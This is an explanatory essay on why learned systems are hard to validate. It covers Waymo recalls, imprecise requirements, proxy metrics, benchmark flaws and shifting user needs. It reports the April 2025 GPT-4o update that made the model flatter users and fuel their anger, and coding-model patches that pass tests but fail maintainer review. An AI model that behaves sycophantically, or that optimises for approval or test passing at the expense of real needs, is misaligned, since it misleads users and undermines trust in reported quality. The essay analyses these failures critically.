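Engineers can write a longer list. BDD100K, a public collection of driving data, also labels the type of scene, such as a city street, a car park or a tunnel. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of what can go wrong in computer vision, had nearly 1,500 entries when Kuwajima and colleagues consulted it in 2019. But they knew of no settled method for deciding when test data are complete, and they describe the types of road, traffic light and road user as uncountable. They propose that people specify as much as they can in words and let example data cover the rest. This is a sensible division of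 work, but nobody can then say exactly what the unspecified part contains.

### Twenty combinations out of 1,464

Kuwajima and colleagues also examined how well an existing quality standard, the ISO/IEC 25000 series, works for learned models. The series is the source of the phrase "stated and implied needs". Its smallest units are quality measure elements, which are single counts or measurements. For example, engineers divide the hours of operation by the number of failures, both of which are elements, to get the mean time between failures.

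The team checked 366 elements against four traits of learned models: the lack of a requirements specification, a design specification, robustness to small changes in the input, and transparency. In 20 of the 1,464 combinations (1.4%), the trait made the element impossible to measure or likely to be wrong.

This small share may understate how much learning affects the standard, because it gives every element the same weight and many elements have nothing to do with how the software makes its decisions. For example, the standard has 126 elements for data quality, which here means the quality of data stored in the system, such as customers' postal addresses. Missing addresses are no harder to count when the system contains a learned component.

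Validation requires some of the affected elements, including the total number of distinct contexts in which the product has to work and the number of further contexts in which people might use it. Kuwajima and colleagues explain that a learned model's conditions of use are implicit in its training data, so there is no explicit list to count.

Engineers cannot calculate coverage without knowing the total number of contexts. Suppose a hospital knows that its early-warning tool works in 12 contexts, such as a surgical ward at night. Its coverage is 80% if the tool has to work in 15 contexts altogether, but 6% if it has to work in 200.

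An observed count can also miss failures, because the rarest kinds may not occur during the period observed. A system with a heavy tail of rare failures will therefore seem more reliable than it is.

The 1.4% also depends on how one counts. Three elements appear twice, under different traits, so the analysis marks 17 separate elements as affected, or 4.6% of the 366. These are one team's judgements, and some seem lenient. The team marked none of the 21 elements for freedom from risk as affected, although the harm recorded in a few contexts is a poor guide to the harm in others. The percentage mainly reflects how many other things the standard covers, so the analysis is most useful as a list of what engineers can no longer measure.

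### Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in 15 metropolitan areas. Between December 2025 and November 2026, it issued at least five safety recalls. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means new software or new limits on where they may go. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes the reports Waymo must file.

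These reports help separate two kinds of failure. If nobody had foreseen a condition, the description of the environment was at fault. If Waymo had foreseen it and the car responded badly, the fault lay in the design or testing, and a fuller description would not have prevented the failure.

**School buses.** American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped, but some drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove past the bus to clear the road.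 Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 cars by 17 November.

Waymo had foreseen school buses, since it had one rule about stopping for them and another about not obstructing them, but the software gave priority to the wrong one. A software update introduced the fault, while the streets and the buses stayed the same.

The November update did not solve the problem. Koopman cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help train the cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model handles most of the processing from camera to steering, because it is hard to know which new data will remove an unwanted behaviour. Alternatively, the new data may not have resembled the incidents, or the fault may still have been in the order of priorities, which more examples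 of buses might not correct.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars on 9 November 2026. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished the repair. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. NHTSA will investigate what caused the later incidents, so it is too early to classify them.

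"Passing a school bus" also covers several situations. In its questions to Waymo, NHTSA distinguished between a bus that seems about to load or unload, a bus that is doing so, a bus that is finishing, and a bus with its stop arm out at any time. A car can check for an extended arm, but it has to anticipate what a bus will do to recognise that the bus is about to unload.

**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. As Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo had foreseen this condition too, since the system could detect it, but the car responded wrongly.

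On the same day, Waymo restricted its cars' operation at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-based controls and changes to the cars' maps. It then formally recalled 3,791 cars while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo had to base the interim rule on weather and location because nobody can know in advance exactly which roads will flood. The rule therefore keeps cars off many dry roads, and it could still allow them onto a road flooded by a burst water main.

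On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents. In June it decided on a recall, citing these 13 incidents and an unspecified number of others. It began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

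Construction zones are an ordinary part of driving, and the Phoenix closures were planned, so anyone could have known about them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area incidents to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. If the priorities were wrong, this was another case of the system responding badly to a foreseen condition. If the system did not recognise the zone, its training data may have lacked similar-looking closures, which would be a gap in the description of the environment even though "construction zone" was on the list.

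The June software did not stop Waymo cars from entering closed freeway lanes. They did so eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the new recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

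On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, it filed a recall over the closed lanes before it had a remedy. Waymo attributed the incidents to unusual circumstances, but a condition that had already led to one recall was no longer unforeseen.

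Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, about police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had obeyed an officer's directions, the officer was then briefly obstructed, and a collision followed. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

The rolling roadblock and the hidden officer are the best candidates for conditions that nobody had foreseen. Both resemble Koopman's stop signs, where familiar things form a combination with its own rule. Slow cars, police cars and an empty shoulder are all common, but together they mean that nobody may pass. A driver who briefly loses sight of an officer should still obey the officer's last signal. The published accounts do not show, however, whether Waymo's engineers had considered either case but provided for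 it badly.

### How much the recalls prove

Waymo had foreseen the conditions involved in most of these failures, so they are weaker evidence that environments are hard to describe than the number of recalls might suggest. They also count against Koopman's further claim that any mistake by a self-driving car without faulty equipment is by definition an edge case, something the car had too little training for. Applying that claim to the first school-bus recall would direct attention to the training data and away from the software release that triggered the fault.

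But recalls are a biased sample of failures, because a regulator or company needs a recurring condition before it can identify a defect. Eleven cars in unrelated kinds of trouble may not lead to any recall, since they don't form a pattern as eleven cars in closed lanes do. If the tail is heavy, most unusual events are unrelated, and recall reports will rarely mention them.

Whether engineers foresaw a condition also depends on how specifically one describes it. Waymo must have listed "construction zone" from the start, but it may not have listed "a gap between cones that looks like a way round some other hazard". Closed-lane incidents may have returned after the June update because "construction zone" covered more varieties than the engineers had trained and tested for, though a flawed repair would explain their return equally well. Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than comparable human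 drivers, but a fleet can have a good average record and still keep failing in one kind of place.

### What learning adds

These problems also arise without machine learning. Bridges are exposed to winds that nobody has measured, and the aircraft whose software mishandled a wet runway at Warsaw had no learned component. Kuwajima and colleagues write that the problem of open environments is not directly related to machine learning, but they treat it as a common challenge because engineers use learned models to deal with such environments.

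Removing the learned component would not produce a description of the environment. Engineers train a pedestrian detector because nobody can write down what all pedestrians look like. Learning helps here, since a detector may recognise somebody under an umbrella even though no one listed umbrellas. But it also removes some of the ways engineers can find out where the system stops working.

The mistaken assumption at Warsaw was written down as a sentence about the wheels, so a pilot who read it could have asked about aquaplaning. The system that had trouble with yellow clothing relied on an equally false assumption, but nobody had written it down. It was present only as a gap in a large collection of images, and reviewers can't easily spot something that a million images all lack.

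Bridge engineers can also allow for what they don't know with a safety margin. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will hold 10, so they can test it with a load heavier than any they expect and rely on it for everything lighter. Camera images have no such order, so no single street scene can show that a detector will handle all the others. A detector that copes with a crowded junction in the rain may still miss one person in a yellow coat on a clear day.

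The errors are also likely to fall where engineers are least able to notice them. The National Academies note that learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes on less common ones, because this keeps the overall error rate low. In a heavy tail, engineers have the fewest examples of those less common cases.

Gaps in the description of the environment matter more because the system cannot always tell when it has met something new, and so may not slow down or ask for help. Novelty detectors compare a new object with the kinds the system already knows, but a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If every vehicle in the training images stood on the road, training did not require the network to represent height above the ground, so it may mistake a car hanging from a crane for an ordinary car some way ahead. The National Academies conclude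 that more varied training data makes such misses less likely, but that there is no guarantee the data varies in every way that will matter.

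## Why can users' needs not be stated precisely?

Users' needs change over months and years, but they are hard to state even at a single moment. If a driverless taxi could recognise everything it met, including a car hanging from a crane, its engineers would still have to decide what it should do about each thing, and for whose benefit. Their answer is the requirement, R, in Jackson's argument.

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022) point out in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning* that quality requirements, such as safety or usability, are difficult to express even for traditional software, and harder still to validate. With a learned component, a team often has to explore its data before it can define the problem. A hospital might ask for six hours' warning of a patient's deterioration and then discover that its records only allow a prediction two hours ahead.

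### What counts as a pedestrian

The example specification from Kuwajima and colleagues requires a model to recognise 90% of pedestrians on fine days. To check that figure, a tester has to decide whether somebody pushing a bicycle, somebody on a skateboard or somebody halfway out of a parked car counts as a pedestrian.

Suppose the test images show 1,000 people who are plainly on foot and 60 doubtful cases. The detector finds 920 of the people plainly on foot and 30 of the doubtful cases. It scores 92% without the doubtful cases and 89.6% with them, so whether it meets a 90% requirement depends on whether the tester counts them as people on foot.

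The word "pedestrian" has no sharp boundary, so a sharper camera would not settle whether it covers somebody pushing a bicycle. Engineers can choose a boundary, but counting every doubtful case as a pedestrian may not be safest. The planning software treats pedestrians and cyclists differently, and somebody pushing a bicycle may get on it and soon be moving at four times walking speed. The best boundary therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses the label.

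### Needs that people cannot list

An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before being able to explain how. If engineers building an early-warning tool ask for the signs, the nurse will list the ones that are easy to name, such as pulse and breathing, and the tool will get only those. The engineers would learn more by showing the nurse past cases and recording the nurse's judgements.

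Other needs are easy to state, but people think of them only when a system violates them. For example, nobody ordering a taxi thinks to ask not to be dropped on a traffic island. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find such needs.

Programming provides a well-documented example of an instruction that leaves out what an expert knows. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes enter a project, to turn their own standards into test criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. One task is to write a new function that prints warnings and to use it wherever the program issues one. When a warning ran to several lines, the model Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest.

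The user sees the same text either way, but this solution fails the criteria because it relies on the function and the old method always sending text to the same place. If somebody later changes the function, the first line of a warning could go to one place and the rest to another. A maintainer naturally thinks of that future change, but the task description doesn't mention it.

### Riders and firefighters

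Clearly stated needs can also conflict, which leaves engineers without a requirement. A taxi passenger wants to reach the airport, while a firefighter at a burning house wants the street clear and the hose intact. If the hose lies across the only road, the taxi can't satisfy both, and stating either need more precisely won't resolve the conflict.

Somebody has to rank users' needs. Engineers can write the ranking as a list of rules in order of priority, so that a car breaks a lower rule before a higher one. A written order would at least let a reviewer spot a mistake like the one behind Waymo's first school-bus recall, where the wrong rule took priority. But a strict order can also produce bad results. If "keep clear of emergency crews" always outranks "get the passenger there", the taxi will wait behind a fire hose even if its passenger is having a heart attack.

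Users of the same product may also disagree. In April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference", in a post reproduced by Longterm Wiki. Settings that let each user choose a tone deal with much of this disagreement, but they don't help people outside the conversation, such as a colleague about whom a user is drafting an angry letter.

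### Specifying the whole system instead

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the whole vehicle's behaviour, such as a minimum distance from every object, which would avoid the vague concepts but leave the learned component without an exact specification. They believe the whole system will be easier to specify than its learned component "in many if not most cases". They think a rough specification would be enough for testing the component, and that software could infer one from examples of behaviour.

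Testing against a precise specification can work well. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) built *VERIFAI*, a toolkit that searches simulated scenes for ones in which a system violates its specification. In one experiment, a broken-down car and some traffic cones blocked the road. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the test car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The specification required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot as it changed lanes.

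The toolkit varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. Its tests showed that the network could not detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The test car then changed lanes too late and crashed into the broken-down car. The researchers found this fault in the detector without defining a cone in terms of pixels or stating how accurate the detector should be.

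They could do so because a crash is plainly wrong and a simulator records where every cone stands. Another of their experiments is an even better example. A learned controller had to balance a pole on a cart without letting the cart move more than about 2.4 metres or the pole tilt more than about 12 degrees. It failed in 38 of 1,000 random set-ups. Those two limits are the entire requirement, because somebody invented the task and nobody needs the cart to do anything else.

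A single minimum distance works less well on a city street. If the minimum is one metre, a taxi two metres wide cannot drive between two rows of parked cars 3.5 metres apart, because it would have only 75 centimetres on each side. If the engineers lower the minimum to half a metre, the taxi gets through, but it may also pass a child at that distance without slowing down. They will probably want one distance for parked cars, a larger one for children, and none for a drifting plastic bag. The specification would then depend on words like "child" and "plastic bag", which the proposal was meant to avoid.

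Undefined words like "child" cause fewer problems in a specification for the whole taxi than in one for the detector. A simulator labels each figure, so testers don't have to define "child" in pixels to find out whether the taxi came too close to one. But Seshia and colleagues also want the car to check on the road, with its own sensors, that it is meeting the specification. To do that, it must rely on the detector to tell a child from a plastic bag, and nobody could specify the detector.

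A police officer directing traffic is a harder case. A taxi can keep its distance from every object and still fail, either by ignoring the officer or by waiting until the officer leaves. The rule "proceed when the officer signals the car to proceed" is not precise enough, because the officer may be waving to the driver behind or beckoning a colleague. If the engineers add that the signal must be meant for the taxi, the specification includes a judgement about what another person intends. The task itself is vague, whether the engineers specify the detector or the whole car.

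Experienced drivers watching a recording would probably agree, most of the time, on whether the taxi had behaved sensibly. People can therefore recognise when the taxi has met the need, even though they can't write a test that checks for it.

The proposal is strongest where a physical measurement captures the harm. Such measurements cover most collisions, the worst harm a taxi can cause, but miss much of what makes a taxi useful. A chat assistant has hardly any physical behaviour to measure, and the harm from a bad answer depends on who reads it and what they do next.

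### When a measurement replaces the need

Developers who can't measure a need directly usually measure a proxy, which is something that tends to go with it. For a chat assistant, a common proxy is the share of answers that users give a thumbs-up.

Suppose that 80% of users give a thumbs-up to a correct answer to a factual question and 30% to a wrong one. Suppose also that 60% give a thumbs-up to an honest opinion on their weak business plan and 75% to a flattering one. A developer can use these ratings to look for errors, because wrong answers get fewer thumbs-ups. But if the developer trains the model to earn more thumbs-ups, it will become both more accurate and more flattering. The approval rate will rise for both reasons, and nobody can tell from the rate how much of the rise comes from flattery.

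Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by having the model write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

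The update went through four kinds of check before its release:

| Check | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Stored test questions | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety evaluations | These mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

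OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. It finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But the release process did not include a test for it, so the written requirement had no effect on the release decision.

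OpenAI has since added such tests. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements look good, to give hands-on testing more weight and to try some updates on volunteers first. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to weight feedback heavily towards users' long-term satisfaction. That may be a better proxy, since people may tire of flattery, but it is still a proxy, because somebody could be satisfied for years with an assistant that never contradicts them.

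OpenAI's explanation of the cause is an early assessment. Its account includes no results from training the model with one change left out at a time, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have mattered more or less than the company thought. Hindsight may also make the testers' unease look wiser than it was. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well, and a company that stopped every update that made testers uneasy might hold back many good ones.

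### Code that passes its tests

Programming provides the best measurements of the gap between a proxy and a need, because researchers can compare a piece of code's automatic test results with a maintainer's judgement of the same code.

In a small study reported in its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed all the hidden tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers examined 15 attempts by hand, including four that had passed, and found none that a maintainer could accept unchanged. Of the four that had passed, all had inadequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not do its main job correctly.

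The code that passed was still useful. The researchers estimated that fixing it would take 26 minutes on average, whereas the original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for the tasks. These estimates were rough, and the researchers did not maintain the projects themselves.

METR (2026) therefore had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know which patches came from a model. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. After adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers, METR found that about half the patches that passed the tests were still unacceptable. Some were merely untidy, but others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem.

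The models, released between mid-2024 and September 2025, had one attempt at each task, while a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. The result is still good evidence about the tests, because the maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests were run on.

Tests can also reject code that a maintainer would accept. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. In another, the description covered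 one fault, but the tests checked that three were fixed.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the collection, even if the other 362 problems are sound. Epoch AI, a research group, put the share at only 5–10%. The tests came from real projects, where programmers had written them to check one particular change. They were adequate for that, but a different solution to the same problem could fail them.

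The FrontierCode benchmark is an attempt to write down more of what maintainers want. Its criteria cover whether a patch touches only the files it needs to, whether the model's tests fail on the old code, and whether the code follows the project's conventions. A patch that fails any of the criteria designated as blockers scores zero.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has stricter criteria and larger tasks than version 1.1. The best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 45.5% and 42.8%. These scores are weighted totals across the criteria, so they do not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5% of the patches. Version 2.0 also separates the models more. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, less than five points behind Opus 5.5, but 23.9% on version 2.0, more than 21 points behind. Someone choosing between the two by the earlier criteria would have thought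 them nearly equal. The larger tasks may account for part of the change, since Cognition changed the criteria and the tasks at the same time.

### Criteria that change during grading

Rubrics like these are based on the assumption that experts know their criteria before they see the work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues questioned it in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects automatic checks that match the grades. They watched nine people who worked with language models professionally use the tool, and interviewed them.

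The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. When they saw an unexpected kind of output, some added a new criterion or reinterpreted an old one. The researchers named this "criteria drift". As a result, the same person's early and late grades may be based on slightly different criteria. A team that fixes its criteria on the first day does so before it has seen most of what the system does.

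With nine participants and no comparison group, the study can show that drift happens but not how common it is. It also cannot show whether the later criteria were better. Participants may have understood their needs more clearly, or they may simply have got used to what the model produced. A stronger test would have the same people grade the same outputs twice, with and without seeing other outputs in between.

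The history of SWE-bench Verified is consistent with drift on a larger scale. When OpenAI created the collection in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In 2026, auditors who knew where a strong model kept failing found flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems that remained. But the auditors and the original reviewers were different people using different procedures, so this is not a direct test of drift.

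### How much expert judgement recovers

Cognition's method for writing rubrics allows for experts leaving things out. After drafting the criteria for a task, the author acts as a lazy programmer and tries to get a good score with an incomplete solution. If that works, a criterion is missing. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution, and if it fails, the rubric is too rigid. Finally, the author writes four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores differ as they should. Each exercise gives the expert something concrete to object to, and objecting is easier than listing requirements from memory.

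Lu and colleagues report that the finished benchmark accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for all 150. The benchmark specifies in detail what is acceptable for those 150 tasks, but it doesn't cover new requests from users.

Panels of experts are another way to recover unstated needs, and their members' judgments can be compared. Along with the AI patches, METR's maintainers reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. They seem to have agreed with the earlier decisions fairly well on whether code was nearly right, but less well on whether it was good enough to accept.

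Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the maintainers were working without their usual automatic checks. The 68% baseline also comes from just 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore gets an adjusted score of 50%, but it would get 62% with the lower baseline and 42% with the higher one.

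OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of 286 suspect tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, one by human engineers, with five on each task, and one by AI agents under a researcher's supervision. The engineers marked 249 tasks as broken, compared with 200 in the agents' review. Where a type of flaw was named in the agents' review, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The reviews differed most over tests that let incomplete work through, which were identified as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks by the engineers and 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use it.

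So a panel can judge serious faults fairly dependably, but borderline cases less so. Developers can treat borderline ratings as uncertain and ask more people about those cases.

High agreement, however, shows only that a panel's members want similar things. Suppose nine taxi riders and one firefighter vote on whether the car should drive over the hose, and the riders all want to get to the airport. Agreement is 90%, and adding more riders would raise it.

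## How do needs and surroundings change after release?

Even a panel with enough firefighters can only judge what people need at the time it meets. After release, people find new uses for a system, events change which answers are right, and users come to expect more. A system that passed a sound validation can therefore fail the same people months later, even if its code hasn't changed.

### Three changes in one formula

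The expected loss is the average cost of a system's errors to the people who depend on it. At time t it is

L_t = Σ P_t(x) · P_t(y | x) · ℓ_t(f(x), y)

The sum runs over every input x and every possible right answer y. P_t(x) is how often x occurs, and P_t(y | x) is the probability that y is the right answer to x. The system's output is f(x), and ℓ_t measures how much it matters to people to get f(x) when the right answer is y. Each of these terms can change except f, because the model stays as it was at release.

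- **The mix of inputs, P_t(x).** A hospital with an early-warning tool opens a cancer ward. The National Academies point out that error rates rise when rare cases become more common.
- **The right answer, P_t(y | x).** After an election, "Who is the prime minister?" has a different answer. After a hospital adopts a better treatment, the same blood results may predict deterioration less often.
- **What users value, ℓ_t.** Nurses who put up with ten false alarms a shift when the tool was new may put up with only three a year later.

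A change in the mix or in the right answer can make Jackson's environment assertion, E, false. A change in what users value alters the requirement, R.

Common definitions of drift leave out changes in what users value. Distribution shift, for example, refers only to a change in the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes concept drift as the problem of learning when the distribution of instances changes over time. An instance is an input together with its outcome, so this description covers changes in the mix of inputs and in the right answer for a given input, but treats the loss as fixed.

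The definition also covers users' values if y is the user's own verdict, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", because a change of taste is then a change in P_t(y | x). But this only helps a team that keeps asking users for new verdicts. Labels from last year reflect users' tastes at that time, and a check on incoming requests would not detect the change if people were still typing the same things.

### An unchanged assistant that gets worse

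Suppose an assistant satisfies 90% of the people who ask for facts and 60% of those who ask for advice. The table covers four periods in which the developer changes nothing about the assistant.

| Period | Factual / advice requests | Satisfied with facts | Satisfied with advice | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 70% / 30% | 90% | 60% | 81% |
| People ask for more advice | 40% / 60% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
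| They also expect better advice | 40% / 60% | 90% | 50% | 66% |
| Some facts also go out of date | 40% / 60% | 80% | 50% | 62% |

A stored test would give 81% in every period, because its requests, answers and grades don't change. The developer could detect the drop from 81% to 72% just by counting the new requests and reweighting the stored results. To detect the further ten-point drop, it would need new judgements from users and a new check of the stored answers.

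How much each change lowers satisfaction depends on the order in which the changes happen. In the table, higher expectations lowered satisfaction by six points because most requests were already for advice. If expectations had risen first, while the mix of requests was unchanged, satisfaction would have fallen by only three points, to 78%, and the move towards advice would then have lowered it by another twelve.

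### What people ask ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so no researcher read them. The team checked the model's sorting against human judgements on a public collection of conversations.

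OpenAI has since released a longer series, based on a million consumer messages a month. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through its files. Both series show large changes:

| Share of messages | Chatterji and colleagues, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | OpenAI's newer data, July 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% → 24% | 34.1% → 21.4% |
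| Practical guidance | about 29% throughout | 26.1% → 28.1% |
| Technical help | 12% → about 5% | 13.5% → 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2% → just over 7% | 2.0% → 8.8% |
| Related to work | 47% → 27% | 51.6% → 32.2% |

The two series are not continuous, although both used the same instructions for sorting messages. The newer one puts work at 32.2% in September 2026, above the 27% the older one gives for June 2025. Southern (2026) also notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the share of messages seeking information rose less in the new data than in the old. The direction of change is therefore better established than its size.

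A need can persist, or even grow, while its share of messages falls. Work-related messages rose from 213 million to 716 million a day between June 2024 and June 2025, but other messages grew much faster. People may also have started using other tools for some needs. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that its figures probably under-represent business and technical use.

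Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of work messages fell mainly because existing users changed their habits, not because different people joined. Among the earliest users, that share followed almost the same path as among all users. A trial with those early users in 2024 would therefore have given the wrong mix of messages for 2025, even though it covered the right people. The ages of users also shifted. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the share of messages from people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from those aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

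At Anthropic, new users and the academic calendar seem to have mattered more. Anthropic (2026) compared a million conversations from February with its sample from the previous November. On Claude.ai, its consumer service, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Some students were on winter break, and more casual users had begun to sign up. Personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. The part of the change caused by the holidays would presumably reverse in term time, so even a representative sample from one month can misrepresent another.

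Satisfaction appears to vary with the type of use, as in the invented example, so a change in the mix could move the average by several points. Chatterji and colleagues looked for signs of approval or annoyance in each user's next message. Among exchanges with a clear sign either way, good ones outnumbered bad ones by more than seven to one in self-expression, such as chat and personal reflection (about 88% good), 2.7 to one in technical help (about 73%) and 1.7 to one in media requests (about 63%).

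The overall ratio nevertheless improved, from about three to one in late 2024 to more than four to one by July 2025. OpenAI was changing the models throughout, so we can't tell from these figures how an unchanged model would have fared. They do show that a developer can outpace changing needs by continually releasing new versions, but each version then needs validating too.

### Needs that the product creates

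Some needs appear only after a product can meet them. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after ChatGPT gained new image-generation features, and stayed well above their old level once the excitement passed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that media requests rose again, to 7.8% of messages, after it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) suspects that new features, including file creation and memory, led people to work more collaboratively with Claude in late 2025.

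Individual users also find more uses for a system over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the number can't fall.

People can even come to need a product's conversational style. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, before retiring it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Eight months later, supporters were still campaigning to save it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter, who valued how GPT-4o kept up with jokes and tone of voice,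 proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model to preserve it.

Nobody could have listed this need before GPT-4o existed. Once people were used to it, they compared its successor with it, so an answer that would have pleased a newcomer could disappoint them. In the formula, this is a change in ℓ_t. A campaign shows that some users feel strongly, but not how many, or whether getting what they want would make them better off. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had also made its answers flattering, until OpenAI withdrew the update.

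### Lehman's explanation

Software engineers knew about this cycle long before chat assistants existed. The best-known account is *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution* (1980) by Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Lehman distinguished programs that a specification defines completely, such as a square root routine, from programs that carry out a human or social activity, which he called E-type programs.

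An E-type program becomes part of the activity it serves. For example, a hospital installs an early-warning tool, and nurses begin to plan their rounds around its alerts. They then want alerts that suit the new rounds, so the developers change the tool, and the nurses adapt again. Lehman's law of continuing change holds that developers must keep adapting such a program or it will become less and less satisfactory. Lehman later added that a program must keep gaining functions to keep its users satisfied, and that its quality will seem to decline unless developers adapt it to its changing surroundings.

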